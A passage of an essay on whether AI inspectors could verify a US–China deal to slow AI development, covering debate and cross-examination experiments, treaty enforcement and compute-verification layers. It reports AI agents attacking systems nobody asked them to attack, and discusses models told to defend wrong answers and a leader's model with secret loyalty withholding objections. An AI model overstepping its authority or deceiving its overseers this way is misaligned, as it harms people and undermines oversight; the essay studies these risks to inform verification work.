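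Newer results are mixed too. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised the accuracy of human judges from 41% to 58%. But Shulman's arrangement has only one strong model, and its loyalty is in doubt. The nearest equivalent in that study is a single model that argues for an assigned answer, right or wrong, while the judge asks questions. This did not make human judges more accurate, and the accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker AI judge, fell from 84% on its first answers to 77% afterward.

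A good enough critic can help the judge. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one model propose a solution to a coding or logic problem and another agree or disagree with it. In three of five pairings of models, the judge scored 7 to 16 points higher with the critic than with the proposer alone, and in the other two the critic made no difference. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked its claims instead of summarising them. A single critique gave nearly all the benefit.

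The laggard would have trouble finding such a critic. In those experiments, the stronger model also served as the critic. A second copy of the leader's model might share the first one's secret loyalty and hold back its best objections.

The laggard could instead have its own model work through disagreements with the leader's model one step at a time. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tested such a procedure. The procedure beat debate by 6.3% on average with the weakest judges, but did about 3% to 4% worse with stronger ones.

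Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, came closest to testing cross-examination itself. They told Claude Sonnet 4.6 to defend a wrong answer to each of 198 graduate-level science questions, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 challenged it for up to 12 rounds. Haiku rejected 94% of the false defences. When the researchers also told Sonnet that its questioner was a smaller model and that it should keep up a convincing defence, Haiku still rejected 91%.

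Part of that success came from Haiku being strict in general. When Sonnet was answering normally, Haiku accepted only 67% of its correct first answers without a revision, along with 15% of the wrong ones. On Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder test, Haiku accepted 25% of the correct answers and 32% of the wrong ones, so its approval was no longer a sign that an answer was right. A stronger pair did better on the same questions, with Gemini 3.1 Pro accepting 74% of GPT-5.5's correct answers and 37% of its wrong ones.

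The gap between the two sides' models may also widen during an intelligence explosion. According to Elasky and colleagues, a 2025 study of oversight methods, including debate, found that all four succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger.

Cross-examination is more dependable when the questioner doesn't have to judge how convincing an answer is. Zhang and colleagues proved that random checks can limit the chance of accepting a false claim, however clever the other side is, as long as each check has a known chance of exposing it. In one of their examples, a wrong calculation passes each check at most half the time. Even allowing for small mistakes by the checker, a wrong calculation has at most a 3.3% chance of passing five checks, while a correct one has at least a 91% chance. More checks catch more false claims, but they also make an honest party more likely to fail by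 accident.

The laggard could check some treaty claims by random sampling. Suppose the leader submits the logs of 1,000 computing jobs and says that none was part of a banned training run. If 50 of them were, and a full examination of any one would reveal it, about 60 random examinations would expose the lie with 95% probability. If only one was, the laggard would have to examine 950 for the same probability. A large training run would probably leave traces in many logs, making the lie easier to detect. There is no similar list to sample for a promise about how a model will behave next year, so this kind of checking works better for claims about what the leader has done than for claims about what its AI will do.

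## Would trusted verification be enough for a deal, and could it come in time?

Even if the United States and China both trusted an AI to inspect their projects and report honestly, with no backdoor or secret aims, they might fail to reach a deal, or the deal might collapse later. One government might prefer to race. Proof of cheating might arrive too late, or the cheating might happen at a hidden site that the AI never inspects. Both governments might also gradually stop worrying about the danger.

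### A government may prefer the race

An inspector can assure a government that its rival is holding back, but that alone doesn't give the government a reason to do the same. Shulman and Armstrong thought in 2011 that few politicians would give up the large economic and humanitarian gains that AI progress brings along the way because of a distant and unpredictable danger. An outright ban would need strong evidence of a very high near-term risk. They also thought the powers least concerned about the risk were more likely to take the lead, so the government whose consent matters most may be the least worried.

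Some invented numbers show when a deal is possible. Suppose the leader has an 80% chance of winning a race, and the race has a 20% chance of ending in a catastrophe that leaves nothing for anyone. The race is worth 64% of the prize to the leader (0.8 × 0.8) and 16% to the laggard (0.2 × 0.8). If a deal to go slowly together cuts the chance of catastrophe to 5%, it is worth 95% of the prize to the two of them combined. Both gain from any deal that gives the leader between about 67% and 83% of the prize.

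If the laggard instead believes it has an even chance of winning, it will demand at least 42% of the proceeds. The leader still demands 67%, so no division satisfies both. Perfect inspection would not help, because neither side is worried about cheating.

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. He thinks the United States must therefore be prepared to use "the threat of throttling" to get a mutual deal. A credible threat makes refusal less attractive, so the laggard may settle for less. But the threat may also confirm the laggard's suspicion that the deal is meant to hold it back.

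The best reply to this objection is that trusted AI can widen the range of possible deals even though it cannot create a shared interest. Honest advisers could bring the two sides' estimates of the race closer together. Verification could also make a promise to share the gains believable. A laggard has little reason to stop today for a share of future profits unless it will be able to check, years later, that the leader is paying in full.

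### Cheating may come to light too late

States can punish most violations of nuclear treaties after the fact, but Shulman and Armstrong warned that a secret intelligence explosion might make the violator too strong to punish. They noted that the first five nuclear powers tested their bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964. The United States did not use its four-year monopoly to stop the Soviet Union from catching up. Shulman and Armstrong thought a leader in AI could make its monopoly permanent with much less spending and loss of life.

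Detection is therefore useful only if it leaves time to respond. Suppose inspectors have a 20% chance each month of discovering a secret project, and the other side needs two months to respond effectively. If the project needs three months to gain a decisive lead, only a discovery in the first month is early enough, so the chance of useful detection is 20%. If it needs a year, a discovery in any of the first ten months is early enough, and the chance rises to 89%. In the earlier example, deterring a violation that would bring a decisive lead required a chance of at least 83%.

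Negotiators could gain that time by setting the limits well below the dangerous level, so that a violator would still be far from that level when it first broke them. They could also limit stocks of AI chips, since a government with a huge reserve of idle chips could move much faster once it decided to cheat.

Inspectors might not need to prove the violation itself. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper mostly by researchers at the RAND Corporation, points out that a state's refusal to cooperate can count as a sign of guilt, as it does in nuclear non-proliferation. An agreement could make obstruction a violation in its own right, so that the other side wouldn't have to spend months arguing about what is inside a site that inspectors couldn't enter.

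### An inspector cannot judge a site it never sees

An undeclared laboratory sends inspectors no records, but governments could find it by tracking AI chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would cap the number of calculations used to train a model and track AI chips to check compliance. Shulman's remark to Patel that there are "only so many giant server farms", and that people can identify them, supports this approach.

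Small gaps in the count could still matter. If a country has a million AI chips and 2% of them are missing from the records, 20,000 chips are unaccounted for. Baker and colleagues define large-scale computing as the use of thousands of chips for several months, so the missing chips could support a large-scale project. Better algorithms would make the problem worse. If the computing needed for a dangerous model halved every year, a job that needs 8,000 chips today would need only 1,000 in three years.

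However, a secret project also needs engineers, electricity and people who keep quiet. Suppose a whistleblower programme, staff interviews and foreign intelligence each have a 30% chance of exposing a hidden site in time. If their failures are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 66%. That would deter the ordinary violation in the earlier example, which required a 43% chance of detection, but not a violation that brings a decisive lead. The failures may not be independent, since a government that frightens its staff into silence defeats both the whistleblower programme and the interviews.

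### Governments may stop believing in the danger

Shulman conceded that an agreement may also fail because safety work succeeds and people round the remaining risk down to zero. If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people, a 1% risk still means 80 million expected deaths, and a 0.1% risk eight million. At some point the benefits of going ahead may justify the remaining risk, but the two governments may disagree about when.

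Shulman's reply was that extra time lets governments deal with each other repeatedly, with each able to see that the other is complying. The standard theory of repeated games shows why this helps. Suppose that each year of mutual restraint is worth 10 to a state, a year of cheating is worth 16, and every year of the open race that follows is worth 3. If the state values next year at δ times this year, it should keep the deal when

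10/(1 − δ) ≥ 16 + 3δ/(1 − δ)

This means δ must be at least 6/13, or about 0.46, so even a fairly impatient government would comply. But the values may change if racing comes to look safer. If a year of cheating is worth 18 and each year of the race is worth 8, δ must be at least 0.8.

The calculation also assumes that the victim can retaliate next year. Tit for tat can support a long series of small steps, but it cannot deter a single violation that ends the contest. Governments could reduce the danger by agreeing in advance which test results would permit each further step, so that neither side could decide for itself which risks are negligible.

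### Could AI enforce the treaty as well?

An AI that could respond to a violation as soon as it found one would remove the delay between detection and punishment. In the example of the three-month project, a discovery in any of the three months would be early enough, so the chance of detecting the project in time would rise from 20% to 49%.

In chapter 11 of *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom considers an enforcement agency that the parties to a treaty would build together. Unlike the enforcement Shulman and Armstrong suggested in 2011, this agency would not require one side to win the race first.

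But the agency would need enough power to stop a major state, perhaps by shutting down its data centres or disabling its weapons. Whoever captured the agency, or had secretly shaped its aims, would gain that power over every member. A false alarm would also do more harm, because the agency would act before any minister could question it. Shulman and Armstrong warned that a single country with a monopoly on the intelligence explosion might establish a permanent totalitarian state, and an enforcer that nobody could remove would carry a similar risk.

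Baker and colleagues urge caution about tools that can both check compliance and enforce it, such as controls built into chips. As one safeguard, they mention requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. This would stop one country from using the system against another, but it would bring back some of the delay and might give the violator or its allies a veto.

In *Treaty-Following AI* (2025), Maas and Olasunkanmi develop a less centralised idea, in which no outside agency would need the power to disable a country. States would instead use AI agents designed to follow a treaty and refuse orders that would break it. A government that wanted to cheat would then have to do without its best AI agents, or retrain them and risk discovery.

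Such agents might be practical because, as Shulman told Patel, it is easier to check whether an AI follows a rule about its own actions, such as a ban on lying, than whether it has the right goals for society. A ban on working on training runs above a set size is a rule of this kind, and auditors could test many times whether an AI follows it. The agents would still need protection against retraining, and the treaty would have to define the banned work clearly enough for them to recognise it.

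### The trust has to come first

A deal to slow the intelligence explosion is most useful before it begins or in its early stages. At that point researchers will have had little time to test AI inspectors, and even a short lead may be very valuable. Waiting for a better inspector could make the deal come too late, because the research that improves the inspector may also bring the intelligence explosion closer.

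Earlier arms control suggests that verification could take a long time to build. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes Anthropic as saying that verification regimes such as the one for intermediate-range missiles "took decades to build both the infrastructure and the trust". Baker and colleagues are more hopeful. They cite the Cuban Missile Crisis as evidence that a great enough threat can lead rivals to cooperate deeply and fairly quickly, and suggest that a near-disaster with AI, or an experiment that clearly showed a severe danger, might do the same.

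There may not be much time left for a deal. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote in September that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He also described how a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that a similar swarm could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months.

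Governments could get round the timing problem by starting with cruder checks that need no trusted AI. Enforcing a limit this way would give researchers time to build and test an AI inspector, which could later make the judgements that the cruder checks cannot.

### Checking the computers instead

Baker and colleagues divide verification into two parts. Inspectors must confirm that a state's declared computing is what the state says it is, and that the state has no undeclared large-scale computing. They describe six ways to gather evidence, which they call layers. A complete version of any one layer could verify compliance by itself, and several together would cover each other's weaknesses.

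| Layer | How it works | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips log their activity for confidential analysis | Suppliers may be untrustworthy, and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices vetted by both sides compare the data passing between chips with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Physical sensors | Power meters and other sensors help estimate a site's total computing, while a secure computer checks the declared work | Sensors and separate trusted computers have to be built |
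| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations privately | Success depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Staff interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistencies between accounts | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Each state uses its own spies and intercepts | Third parties may be unable to confirm the findings |

The sensors work somewhat like an audit of a company's accounts. Suppose a site declares 800,000 chip-days of work over a 90-day period, where a chip-day is one chip running for one day. Inspectors repeat samples of that work on a trusted computer and get the same results, but the power readings suggest that the site did about 880,000 chip-days. The difference of 80,000 chip-days would keep nearly 900 chips busy for the whole period, and the state would have to explain it.

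None of the six layers requires the two sides to trust the same AI, but governments could use some sooner than others. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to implement, and think the methods based on people could provide some assurance with little preparation. They expect states could get round the chip features, taps and sensors until researchers make substantial progress. The remaining technical work includes building tamper-proof enclosures and using the data passed between a group of chips to check what they ran.

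In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), Scher and Thiergart also found that many of the ideal technical methods were not yet feasible. But they argued that greater access, such as physical inspection of data centres, can often replace them. States would lose secrecy by granting this access, and Coe and Vaynman think that loss is what makes arms control so rare.

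A stricter agreement could be verified with less access. In the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026), who disclaims expertise, suggests that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. It is easier to confirm that a building is idle than to work out what thousands of running chips are doing. Better tools would let the data centres reopen for permitted work, which would make a treaty much easier to accept.

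Counting computations does not show whether a model is dangerous. Baker and colleagues stress that even if inspectors could prove that a state had stayed below a training limit, somebody would still have to show that the limit addressed the risk. AI inspectors would be most useful for such questions, and they could also use some of the same equipment. Two rivals might run a shared AI inspector on computers like the small, jointly secured ones that Baker and colleagues want for checking samples.

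Work on the tools has begun. *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) reported in August on a small group of engineers developing technology for a slowdown. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* calls for many more teams and cites the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. A similar trial for AI could begin with an ordinary data centre and a harmless model, before either government had to rely on the result for its security.

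### The state of talks in early December 2026

The United States and China have started to discuss the risks of AI, but they have not agreed to slow down or to inspect each other. Just before President Xi Jinping's summit with President Donald Trump in September, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (Political Wire, 2026) reported that Trump wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and said China agreed. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reported that the summit produced a plan for a channel to handle AI incidents and a dialogue on AI, with a session due in November.

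The channel could help prevent a misunderstanding, but it relies on each government to report its own accidents. The dialogue may help more with verification. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared tests could give both governments the same evidence of danger, which Shulman thought would make them more willing to cooperate.

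Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that they favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, as BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported. The same day he said he would not allow strong regulations to control AI. Three days earlier, his government had tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips.

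Bessent also announced that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how this would work. The promise would be hard to check, because an outsider who sees a missile launched cannot tell whether a person made the decision or merely pressed a button when a machine recommended it. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

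Proposals for verification go further than the talks. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, recommends using the dialogue to prepare verification measures. It also cites a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination. In November, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) examined what the two countries could learn about verification from their past cooperation.

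Amodei's plan has three steps. First, AI companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, much as some bank supervisors work inside the banks they oversee. Then companies in democracies would agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance.

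The same essay asked the US government not to sell powerful AI chips to China. China's commerce ministry responded with hostility, which Stan (2026) summed up in the headline *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei again called for cooperation with China on safety while keeping the export controls. Those controls may preserve the lead that gives American companies room to slow down, but they also make it easier for Beijing to see a slowdown as a way to keep China behind.

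Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, and Reuters reported in December 2026 that six companies had promised the White House they would hire outside auditors by the end of that month. Neither these company commitments nor the agreements between Washington and Beijing rely on an AI to do the verifying.
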